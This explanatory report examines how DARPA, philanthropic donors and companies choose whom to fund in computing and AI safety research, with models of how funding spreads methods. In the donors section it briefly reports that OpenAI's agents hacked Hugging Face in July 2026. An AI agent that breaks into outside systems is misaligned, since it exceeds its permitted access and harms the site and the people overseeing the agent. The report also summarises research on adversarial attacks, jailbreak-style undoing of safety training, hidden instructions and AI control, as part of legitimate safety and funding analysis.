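Tether complained that the critics never named the research that was not being done. The committee asked William Wulf, a computer scientist and then president of the National Academy of Engineering, to name some. Wulf gave four examples of areas where he considered DARPA absent: computer security that does not depend on keeping attackers outside a perimeter, ways to write reliable software, models of computing closer to the brain's, and teaching software based on how people learn.

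That criticism was too harsh. Tether gave the committee a list of 77 programmes, which included work on computer systems that repair themselves after an attack, models of the brain's functions and machines that learn. DARPA had started its work on learning machines in 2002, in the middle of the supposed retreat, and Wulf admitted that he didn't know enough about it to judge. One project from that work, run by the non-profit institute SRI International, later led to Apple's assistant Siri. An agency can move money away from universities and still pay for research that takes years to mature.

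DARPA's basic research budget also grew, from $55 million in 1999 to $170 million in 2005, and universities' share of it rose from 52% to 59%. This weakens the charge that the agency had given up on basic science. But basic research was only about 6% of DARPA's budget, and universities received nearly four times as much from the accounts for applied work, where milestones and secrecy were more of a problem.

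The evidence that research narrowed is stronger in computer security. A presidential advisory committee found in 2005 that very little of DARPA's money in the field still went to fundamental research, although the agency had traditionally supported projects that looked more than five years ahead. Harsha reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had a similar worry about microchips. It thought DARPA's withdrawal from long-term university research had left no part of the government able to lead, especially on revolutionary ideas. Leighton said Akamai had grown out of a university project that DARPA funded in the 1990s and probably would not have funded by 2005.

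Wulf thought the damage would take about 15 years to appear, because ideas take that long to become products. More than 15 years have passed and American computing has not collapsed. This is only weak evidence against the gloomier predictions, because the National Science Foundation and companies paid for a lot of research in the meantime. We can't know what DARPA's universities would have discovered with another $91 million a year.

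Some of the displaced researchers looked for money elsewhere. Proposals to the National Science Foundation's computing directorate rose from 2,000 in 1999 to 6,500 in 2004, and its director blamed DARPA for part of the increase, though the number of computer scientists was also growing fast. Only 16% of proposals succeeded, and Wulf thought the competition made researchers propose duller ideas. David Patterson of Berkeley turned to the computing industry to sponsor a university project. "We had to find another model," he told IEEE Spectrum. Cutting public money for universities may therefore give companies more say over what universities study, an effect that can't be seen by counting DARPA's own recipients.

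From September 2009, Dugan visited universities, encouraged managers to include basic research in their programmes and made it easier to find out in advance which restrictions applied. None of these remedies reserved a fixed share of funding for universities, which suggests that the agency thought the terms of its awards mattered at least as much as its choice of recipients.

### DARPA's work on AI safety and security

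DARPA's more recent AI programmes mix universities, companies and research institutes, usually within a single call. The large AI developers take part more often as suppliers than as leaders.

The Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to make AI systems give reasons that people could understand and use. Universities led seven of its 11 development teams, including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State. SRI, the Xerox research company PARC, the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and the smaller firm Charles River Analytics led the other four. A separate group studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA set the goal and two broad kinds of task, analysing data and controlling autonomous systems, but let the teams choose their methods. The teams mostly tested their systems on problems of their own, so the results cannot show whether universities or companies produced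 better explanations.

Assured Autonomy, which began at about the same time, sought evidence that vehicles and other machines that keep learning would stay safe. Boeing had an experimental system that used a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway. Researchers at Berkeley worked with Boeing to search simulations for conditions in which the system failed, and then retrained it. The company gave the university a realistic system on which to try its method. Neither would have learned as much alone, so comparing their separate outputs would make little sense.

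DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme started in 2020 and concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model. A few stickers on a road sign, for example, can make a vision system misread it. Intel and Georgia Tech jointly led one team. IBM, Google, the security firm Two Six Technologies and the non-profit MITRE helped to produce software, data and teaching material for testing defences. As one might expect, the large technology companies that DARPA funded directly worked on pre-deployment testing, but university teams worked on the same subject because the call was about defences against attack. IBM had already released its main testing toolbox in 2018, and DARPA's money helped to develop it further, so DARPA was selecting a company that already did this work rather than redirecting its research.

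The AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, was a prize competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It focused on using AI to protect other software and had less to do with the safety of AI models themselves. DARPA offered $29.5 million in all: $1 million each to seven small businesses to help them compete, $2 million each to seven finalists, and $8.5 million to the top three. Prize competitions usually require entrants to find their own money first, and the payments to small businesses addressed this problem.

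Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the competition, chiefly by supplying models and credits to use them, but did not compete for the prizes. A team from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities won. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third, ahead of the teams that universities led on their own. In the final, the systems together found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 68%.

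This is the best direct comparison between universities and companies in any of these programmes, since every team faced the same software under the same rules. The results slightly favour companies and mixed teams. But with only seven finalists, one unusually good team could easily account for the order, and a contest to repair code rewards the engineering that security firms do every day. The results also don't show whether the choice of recipients affects the research agenda, because DARPA set every team the same task. The AI companies may have had some influence on methods, since finalists had good reason to build their systems around the commercial models on offer.

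Two newer programmes, SABER and AI Quantified, were under way in 2025. SABER aims to create a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find out how they might fail in battle, and AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what a model can and cannot do. SABER naturally suits security contractors and AI Quantified suits university mathematicians, so a simple comparison of their recipients would mainly reflect the two problems DARPA chose. There seems to be no public breakdown of either programme's funding by type of recipient.

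The same evidence is missing for most of these programmes. A useful test would need the proposals DARPA rejected as well as those it funded, to see whether companies and universities offered different work under the same call. It would also need a record of whom each manager consulted before writing the call, since that is how recipients influenced the call in the 1990s.

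## How a few donors choose whom to fund in alignment research

Charitable donors paid for alignment research for years before governments set up programmes for it, and some organisations that now win public money still depend on donations. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money.

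### How much the main donors give

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Only part of this money pays for alignment research. Transformer's estimate of $12 million for 2024 covered only alignment and oversight.

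Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, keeps a list of the main donors. The figures in the table come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and many are estimates.

| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | No public way to apply for AI safety work |
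| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Its own research and occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Applications, which a panel assesses |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Applications, which a panel assesses |
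| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Calls for proposals |
| Four smaller donors | $7 million | $33 million | Applications |

Coefficient gave 72% of the 2025 total. The concentration index for that year is 0.54, which corresponds to fewer than two donors of equal size. Manifund's figure for Coefficient includes a fund that also supports work outside AI, but using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers the index only to 0.50. If the 2026 forecasts are right, the index will fall to 0.33, which corresponds to about three equal donors.

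The donors in the table are not all independent of one another. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is supplying the rest. Coefficient also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). The index is therefore a better guide to who makes the decisions than to who provides the money.

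Very few people decide whom to fund in alignment research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is nearly as much as the Alignment Project's whole first round.

### Who receives the money

Three of the grants that Coefficient described in September 2026 total almost $300 million, or about 30% of what it expects to commit this year. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, received more than $70 million for two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million for three years. None of the three is a university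 or a developer of frontier models.

Nobody can reliably divide the rest between universities, non-profits and companies. Coefficient's public database still left out the Resolution and Redwood grants when Manifund checked it.

The older records are more complete for AI governance, the study and practice of how institutions should manage AI. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that went at least partly to this field. Twelve went to universities and one to an AI developer, OpenAI. Six organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, received 21 of the 37. Open Philanthropy sometimes funded the same person at different institutions, as when it supported Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford a year later.

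The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its recommendations in full, so its agenda is easier to examine. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million. The largest, $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of how AI might develop. The concentration index is about 0.023, which is what it would be if 43 recipients had received equal amounts. Funding can therefore be highly concentrated among a few donors even when one donor spreads its money widely.

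Cornell, Oxford and Toronto are the only universities on SFF's list, and together they received 1.7% of the money. Two more projects with university ties received their grants through a separate charity, and including them raises the share to about 4%. At least four recipients are companies, judging by their legal names, and they received about 3%. Nearly all the rest went to non-profits, or to individuals whose grants a non-profit administers. By contrast, most of the British government's Systemic AI Safety Grants went to universities.

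BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, far more than Coefficient makes in a year, but they totalled only $9 million. BlueDot is hardly an alternative to Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025 and later transferred its own programme for people changing career to BlueDot.

### Invitation and nomination

Donors that take general applications expect to give only about 8% of the 2026 total. Coefficient also runs open calls, but it finds most recipients itself. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, whereas a DARPA manager has to convince two people. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him start an institute.

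Outsiders cannot compete for a grant that nobody advertises, but direct invitations can still bring in new people. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the institute is meant to persuade other leading mathematicians, who might never have answered an alignment fund's call for proposals, to work on AI safety.

FAR.AI is a non-profit that does safety research and also gives grants. According to *Grantmaking*, its description of the programme, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million, and only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record are eligible. FAR.AI says it restricts eligibility because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more people, and it planned to add public calls.

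FAR.AI lists four grants, all to university researchers. Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley is trying to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs using weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one. Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara is building automated attacks that test language models for weaknesses. Ashwinee Panda at Maryland is looking for ways to stop users from undoing a model's safety training through clever prompts or further training. Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich is studying several kinds of failure, including poisoned training data, stolen models and hidden instructions in material a model reads.

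Three of these projects are largely about attacks, so they belong to security as much as safety, and all four are pre-deployment research. The nominating experts may have preferred such topics, or they may have known the people who work on them. Either way, the funding seems to have selected researchers already working on these topics more than it changed what researchers worked on. But nomination did get money to universities, which SFF's open applications mostly failed to do.

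### Regranting and fellowships

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to several individuals, called regrantors, and lets each decide whom to fund. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the idea, according to Manifund, which started its own programme in 2023 with about $2 million for the first six months. Regrantors can pay within days, and they can support people who are too little known to attract funding from a large foundation. Manifund (2025) adds that regrantors can fund good projects that Open Philanthropy had to avoid because of the risk to its reputation.

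The best regrantors know a lot of researchers, so they often fund people they know. One of them, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic and mentors at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Manifund was less excited by Hubinger's grant to MATS than by grants to the people Hubinger had mentored there, because the mentees had less money and were less visible. Hubinger was in a good position to judge their work, but an equally able researcher whom no regrantor had met would have had no such chance of a grant.

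In August 2023 Hubinger and three other regrantors gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. SFF recommended another $276,000 for it in 2025, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts this history to raise money, so it naturally features a success. The case still illustrates how an early choice by four people can affect the options available to a much larger donor.

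A donor that pays for someone's training through a fellowship may also be helping to choose a future mentor and funder. The National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy funded Ethan Perez's PhD at New York University, according to a profile copied by Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* describes a $2.4 million grant for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. Perez has also had a budget as a Manifund regrantor, although Perez's research could well have earned both roles without the earlier funding.

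BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, and it introduces recipients of its new-project grants to Coefficient and Longview. Before that, many people got their first funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which ran it, reports that the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. The outgoing managers partly blamed the closure on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, so who can receive money sometimes depends on what a charity's administrators are comfortable with.

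### Open calls and panels

Coefficient's 2025 call for technical proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026). The call was broad, but Coefficient chose the areas. Open calls for small grants attract far more applicants than they can fund. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative under Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33.

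SFF uses both applications and a panel. About 40 people can approve quick "speculation grants", which guarantee recipients a place in the next main round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so these early decisions matter a lot, as they do at the Alignment Project.

In the main round, each panel member estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. A member might value an organisation's first $200,000 highly and the next $200,000 half as much. Tallinn then states how much to trust each member's estimates. Software combines these judgements into suggested grants, which Tallinn can adjust.

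The 2025 round had a main panel with six members and two smaller panels, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom. All three could consider most of the same applications, but they chose very differently. The main panel recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research and training organisation, while the freedom panel recommended just over $1 million. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, received $754,000 from the main panel and nothing from the other two. These figures probably exaggerate the panels' disagreement, because an organisation that receives money from one panel needs less from another. Even so, who evaluated the applications clearly had a large effect on who was funded.

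SFF had expected the freedom and fairness panels to recommend $2–4 million each, but the freedom panel recommended $14 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million. A funder that wants a broader agenda may have more success changing its evaluators than asking the same ones to be open-minded.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI.

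Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was never likely to change OpenAI's research very much, because the founders had announced pledges of $1 billion at its launch. Open Philanthropy later estimated that between 35% and 90% of the grant had supported work on AI governance. Such a wide range for a grant of this size shows how hard it is to trace a donor's money through an organisation that does many things.

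People who worry about AI risk have since disagreed about whether the grant was a mistake. Critics argue that it made OpenAI look more careful about safety than it turned out to be, and so helped a company that sped up the race to build advanced AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have grown anyway, and that it was worth having a director who cared about safety. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned within days. Board seats evidently gave less control than they appeared to, but this does not settle whether $30 million was too much to pay for one.

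### Do shared donors narrow the agenda?

If the same few people provide the money, the training and the advice, researchers have a strong reason to propose whatever those people like. Coefficient Giving accepts part of this argument. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists the chance to explore more research directions as one reason for other donors to join it.

Funders, advisers and recipients overlap extensively. FAR.AI receives money from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, chooses recipients of its own, and sits on a panel that advises on SFF's proposed grants. SFF has named four of that panel's nine members, and three of those four received SFF funding in 2025. JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for SFF in 2025 and then for Lightcone Commons.

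These connections do not always produce favours. Soares and another member of SFF's main panel, Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. MIRI received $1.6 million in that round, but the main panel recommended only $46,000 of it. The freedom panel, which included neither of them, recommended the rest.

The donors' best defence is that they funded questions almost everyone else ignored. Open Philanthropy observed that few people in AI governance shared its interest in "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It found this understandable because the subject was speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon. A university department or a company might well have waited until the problem was closer.

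This reply is convincing for early work on governing very advanced AI, and for the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, which SFF supports through several small groups and individuals. It is much less convincing for FAR.AI's grants, because DARPA was already paying Intel, IBM and Georgia Tech to study attacks on AI models in 2020, and universities had worked on the subject for longer.

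SFF's list is also more varied than the charge suggests. Its grantees include journalism, forecasting and legal advocacy projects, as well as think tanks with quite different politics. Of its five largest recipients, only MIRI became known for alignment research. The other four write AI forecasts, work on AI policy, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or run infrastructure for people who worry about AI risk. Few public research programmes would fund most of this work.

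The agenda does look narrow in its choice of harms. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI received $29 million of the $34 million, and it suggests that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear war and other dangers. Most of the AI money is for work on systems more powerful than today's. A $170,000 grant to Angelina Wang's responsible AI laboratory at Cornell is one of the few exceptions. Someone who wanted to study chatbots' medical errors would have done better to apply to the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants.

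Donors who set out to prevent catastrophes will fund research on catastrophes, so the focus on catastrophes is only partly an effect of having few donors. Ten foundations with the same aims could produce much the same agenda. Other foundations with different aims are funding different work. Ford, MacArthur and eight more have started Humanity AI, a $500 million fund for work on subjects such as democracy, education and the protection of creative work, according to Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026). This suggests that what donors want matters more than how many there are.

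### Money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation may soon be the second-largest donor in the field, nine years after OpenAI took money from Open Philanthropy. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs its work on "AI resilience". It plans to support the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and research on how AI affects young people. Alignment donors have mostly not funded research on young people, which is a deployment-stage topic, so the new money could broaden the agenda.

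Funding from the OpenAI Foundation could make alignment research depend more on OpenAI's success. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still supports it. If the OpenAI Foundation had been Redwood's main donor, a harsh report might have reduced the value of the OpenAI shares that paid for Redwood's work.

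This funding may grow substantially. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Only some of that would go to AI safety, but even 2% would be $800 million a year, more than all the donors in the table combined gave in 2025.

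The older donors also have ties to AI companies. When Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, its investors included Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic. Coefficient has since tried to limit such conflicts. When it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It expects to give $100 million in 2026, compared with the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million.

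Companies can also attach conditions that suit them. Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, has promised $5 million for safety research at universities, non-profits and small start-ups, but excludes start-ups that sell AI training data. Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The gift is very large for the field and will be most useful to researchers whose methods need a lot of computing.

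The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026. When it does, the most informative entries will be any grants to organisations that criticise OpenAI or study ways to restrict companies like it. SFF already funds such work, and Tallinn openly favours speed limits and off-switches for AI, despite having invested in Anthropic. Donors with wealth from AI companies can therefore support work that goes against those companies' interests, but Tallinn is spending his own fortune, while the OpenAI Foundation also has OpenAI's interests to consider.

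## How early grants spread the methods of those who receive them

A company or donor can change a field's methods without persuading any researcher to change theirs, by funding people whose methods already suit it. Those people then publish more and train more students, who learn their methods. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection when the money comes from industry. It is a form of the selection described earlier, but its effects build up over time.

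### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

Holman and Bruner's example is a class of drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. An arrhythmia comes before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who first proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the great majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks to measure.

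Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They also held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended, but they gave none of the three talks on how to measure whether a drug worked. When Winkle noticed possibly deadly side effects and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. Morganroth's own methods had hardly changed since 1978, but by 1986 even researchers without industry money were using arrhythmia suppression as their measure.

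Eventually a large trial measured deaths. According to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) who took one of two such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) who took a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Many of the researchers industry had funded helped to lead the trial, which suggests that the money had not corrupted them.

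However, a two-week test might have become popular without help from drug companies, because it lets a researcher publish far more than a five-year test does. The case doesn't show how much of the change was due to industry money, or whether the money influenced researchers without their noticing. Holman and Bruner built a computer model to find out whether selection would be enough on its own.

### How the model works

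The model has 20 researchers who compare two options, such as giving patients no drug (A) or giving them the drug (B). A succeeds 50% of the time and B 45%. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option they think is better, with some running more trials than others, from 50 to 100. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.

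Researchers also differ in method. One may count a treatment as a success if the heartbeat steadies, and another only if the patient is alive a year later, so the same drug can have different success rates for different researchers. The model draws each researcher's success rate for A from a normal distribution centered on 50%, and their success rate for B from one centered on 45%. If the standard deviation is five percentage points, about 24% of researchers start with a method that makes the drug look better than no drug.

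From time to time one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer's output and first beliefs are random, but the newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. If E_k is the output of researcher k, the chance of copying k is

P(copy k) = E_k / Σ_n E_n

where the sum runs over everyone who stayed. Someone who runs twice as many trials is therefore twice as likely to train the newcomer. Biologists call this a Moran process and use it to study how a trait spreads through a small population.

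In the simulations, industry funds any researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%, three points higher than its true rate. The money pays for 20 more trials a round, or 100 in another version, and doesn't change the recipient's method or beliefs. But the recipients' colleagues see more results in favour of the drug, and more newcomers learn the recipients' methods. Industry money makes researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums have a greater effect. The effect disappears if everyone uses the same method, because industry can't favour one method over another.

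Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported every researcher whose output passed 75 trials. This made the bias from industry funding worse, because industry had already raised the output of the researchers it favoured, so more of them qualified for public money as well. When the public funder ignored industry-funded trials, its grants made the researchers considerably more likely to choose the better option.

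### An example with 20 researchers

Suppose that four of 20 researchers use a method that industry likes. Among these four, and among the other 16, half produce 60 units of research a year and half produce 80. The four therefore produce 280 of the 1,400 units, or 20%. If researchers train successors in proportion to their output, the four train 20% of the successors, and the share of researchers using their method stays the same on average.

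Industry now pays each of the four to produce another 20 units, which raises their share to 24.3%. A public funder then gives everyone with at least 75 units enough money to produce another 50. All four qualify, because industry funding has lifted the two less productive ones from 60 units to 80, but only half of the other 16 do. The favoured method's share rises to 26.9%. If the public funder didn't count the units that industry paid for, only two of the four would qualify and the share would be 23.2%.

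| Funding | Output of the four | Output of the other 16 | The four's share | Chance that their method takes over completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 1,120 | 20% | 20% |
| Industry only | 360 | 1,120 | 24.3% | 64% |
| Industry, and public grants based on all output | 560 | 1,520 | 26.9% | 79% |
| Industry, and public grants that ignore industry-paid output | 460 | 1,520 | 23.2% | 55% |

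The last column uses the standard formula for a Moran process. If the users of the favoured method produce r times as much as the others on average, the chance that everyone ends up using it is

(1 − 1/r⁴) / (1 − 1/r²⁰)

where 4 is the number of researchers who start with the method and 20 is the total. With industry money alone, r is 90/70, or about 1.29. A modest advantage thus has a large effect if it lasts long enough, but that may take a while. If industry is the only funder, the whole field would have to turn over about six times before most researchers used the favoured method. Public grants based on all output would reduce this to four times, and grants that ignored industry-paid output would raise it to eight.

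The harm done by the public grants depends on the threshold. If it were 85 units, only the two most productive of the favoured four would qualify, and their method's share would be 29.1%. If it were 60, everyone would qualify and the share would be 22.6%, lower than with any of the other public grants. So the harm comes from rewarding an advantage that industry has paid for, and a public funder that spreads its money more evenly does less harm.

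A public programme can also create such an advantage by itself. For example, winning one of the Air Force's specified awards made a recipient more likely to win again. If those winners train more people as a result, their methods will spread even if no company has chosen them.

### A company that has to learn whom to fund

Holman and Bruner's model assumes that industry knows exactly how each researcher's method will affect the results. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that no company could know this in advance. They suspected that the assumption was producing the bias, and built a model in which the company has to learn by trial and error.

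Their model has 100 scientists testing a hypothesis that is true but bad for the company. Each scientist's experiments support the hypothesis with a fixed probability, which averages 55% across scientists. In each of 400 rounds the company chooses which scientists to fund, and it learns only about those it funds. It becomes more likely to fund scientists whose results it likes, but it makes half of its choices at random to avoid committing to someone who was merely lucky in the first few rounds.

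The scientists believe whichever side has more evidence. Suppose one of them starts with 600 points for the hypothesis and 400 against. In each round, the company chooses which researchers to fund, and they honestly run 30 experiments, of which ten support the hypothesis. After 100 rounds, the scientist has 1,600 points for the hypothesis and 2,400 against, and now believes it is false.

The modellers were surprised to find that the company could still lead scientists to the wrong answer, and that this was easier when the scientists' methods differed more. If the standard deviation of the scientists' success rates is two percentage points, fewer than one in 100 has a method that usually gives the wrong answer. If it is ten points, about 31 in 100 do, so the company has many such scientists to choose from.

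Philosophers of science usually recommend a variety of methods, because people who work differently notice one another's mistakes. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto accept that argument but warn that a company can exploit the variety. When they added a second funder to their model that chose scientists at random, the company could mislead the field only if methods varied much more. But both funders could afford to support all 100 scientists, so the result is weak evidence about a small public fund competing with a rich industry.

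Nobody in this model retires or trains a successor. The bias comes entirely from which experiments the company pays for, so it could appear within a few years. In Holman and Bruner's model, funding also affects who trains the next generation. That effect takes longer but is harder to undo.

### When a leading scientist dies

Both models are simulations, and real scientists may be less willing to follow whoever publishes most. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides some of the best evidence on how much leading researchers hold back other approaches. It examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. They had received an average of $16.6 million each from the NIH, the US funder of medical research.

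Azoulay and colleagues identified the narrow subfields in which each scientist who died had recently worked, using the same measure of similarity between papers as Myers. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more, and within five years their additional papers made up for the co-authors' decline.

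Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas, and relatively few built on the dead scientist's work. Many of their papers were important, at least as measured by later citations. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

The eminent scientists had seldom kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so prominent. Non-collaborators' output grew by about 18% after the death of a scientist with above-median NIH funding, and by only 1% after the death of one with less. The best-funded scientists were probably also the most accomplished, so this difference doesn't prove that the funding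 itself deterred people.

The study supports part of the argument about early grants, because successful researchers seem to discourage other approaches. But their influence weakened after they died, whereas in Holman and Bruner's model a method can easily outlive everyone who first used it. Former co-authors may have preserved some of the researchers' influence. Outsiders seemed less likely to enter subfields where many of these co-authors sat on grant panels, though the estimates are imprecise.

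It is also unclear whether science would be better off with less of this influence. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so one subfield's gains were losses for others. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared methods to build on. They also expect insiders to keep control more easily in subjects that need expensive equipment. Both points may apply to AI safety, a young field in which some research needs a lot of computing power or access to the most advanced models.

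### Cheap methods and expensive methods in AI safety

The closest equivalent in AI safety to the two-week heart-drug test is probably the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score a model. A benchmark can be quick and cheap to run, while a study of how a model affects its users needs participants, ethical approval and time. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee thought computational research cost less than $1,000 a paper, which presumably excludes salaries. Another had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost the grant for it.

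The interviews also suggest that supervisors pass on their methods, as the model assumes. Some interviewees had supervisors who opposed research with human participants. But students do not always copy their supervisors. One doctoral student, whose supervisor mainly wanted better benchmark scores, planned to work on social questions but felt obliged to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

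If researchers who use benchmarks publish more and train more students, benchmarks will spread no matter who funds the research. A public funder that rewards long publication lists would speed this up. The wording of its funding calls can also matter. Bo and colleagues argue that calls about technical topics discourage proposals for research with people, and they cite the Alignment Project as an example.

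Researchers from all the disciplines in the survey said they would value doing more research with people, and they rated lack of time and money as the biggest obstacles. Technical researchers valued such research less than social scientists and others who study AI's effects on society did. The sample probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, because the interviewees were volunteers and many had done this kind of research. All the study's authors have done it too. But if the answers are even roughly right, the present mix of methods partly reflects a lack of time and money, and larger grants could change it even if researchers' views stayed the same.

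### Companies' influence on methods

Research on social media provides more evidence of companies selecting researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration on the 2020 US election between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and university researchers. The two academics who led it already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve the experiments. The team got data that other researchers could not, which helps with publishing in leading journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not accuse anyone of misconduct, but they worry that researchers who advance in this way later become editors and reviewers and influence which methods the field accepts. Their evidence is mostly examples and doesn't measure how far the field's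 methods have changed.

AI companies can also increase a researcher's output by providing early access to a model or free computing power. Gifts of computing power, like Amazon's and Nvidia's, can favour the methods that need it most, even if the company doesn't choose the recipients.

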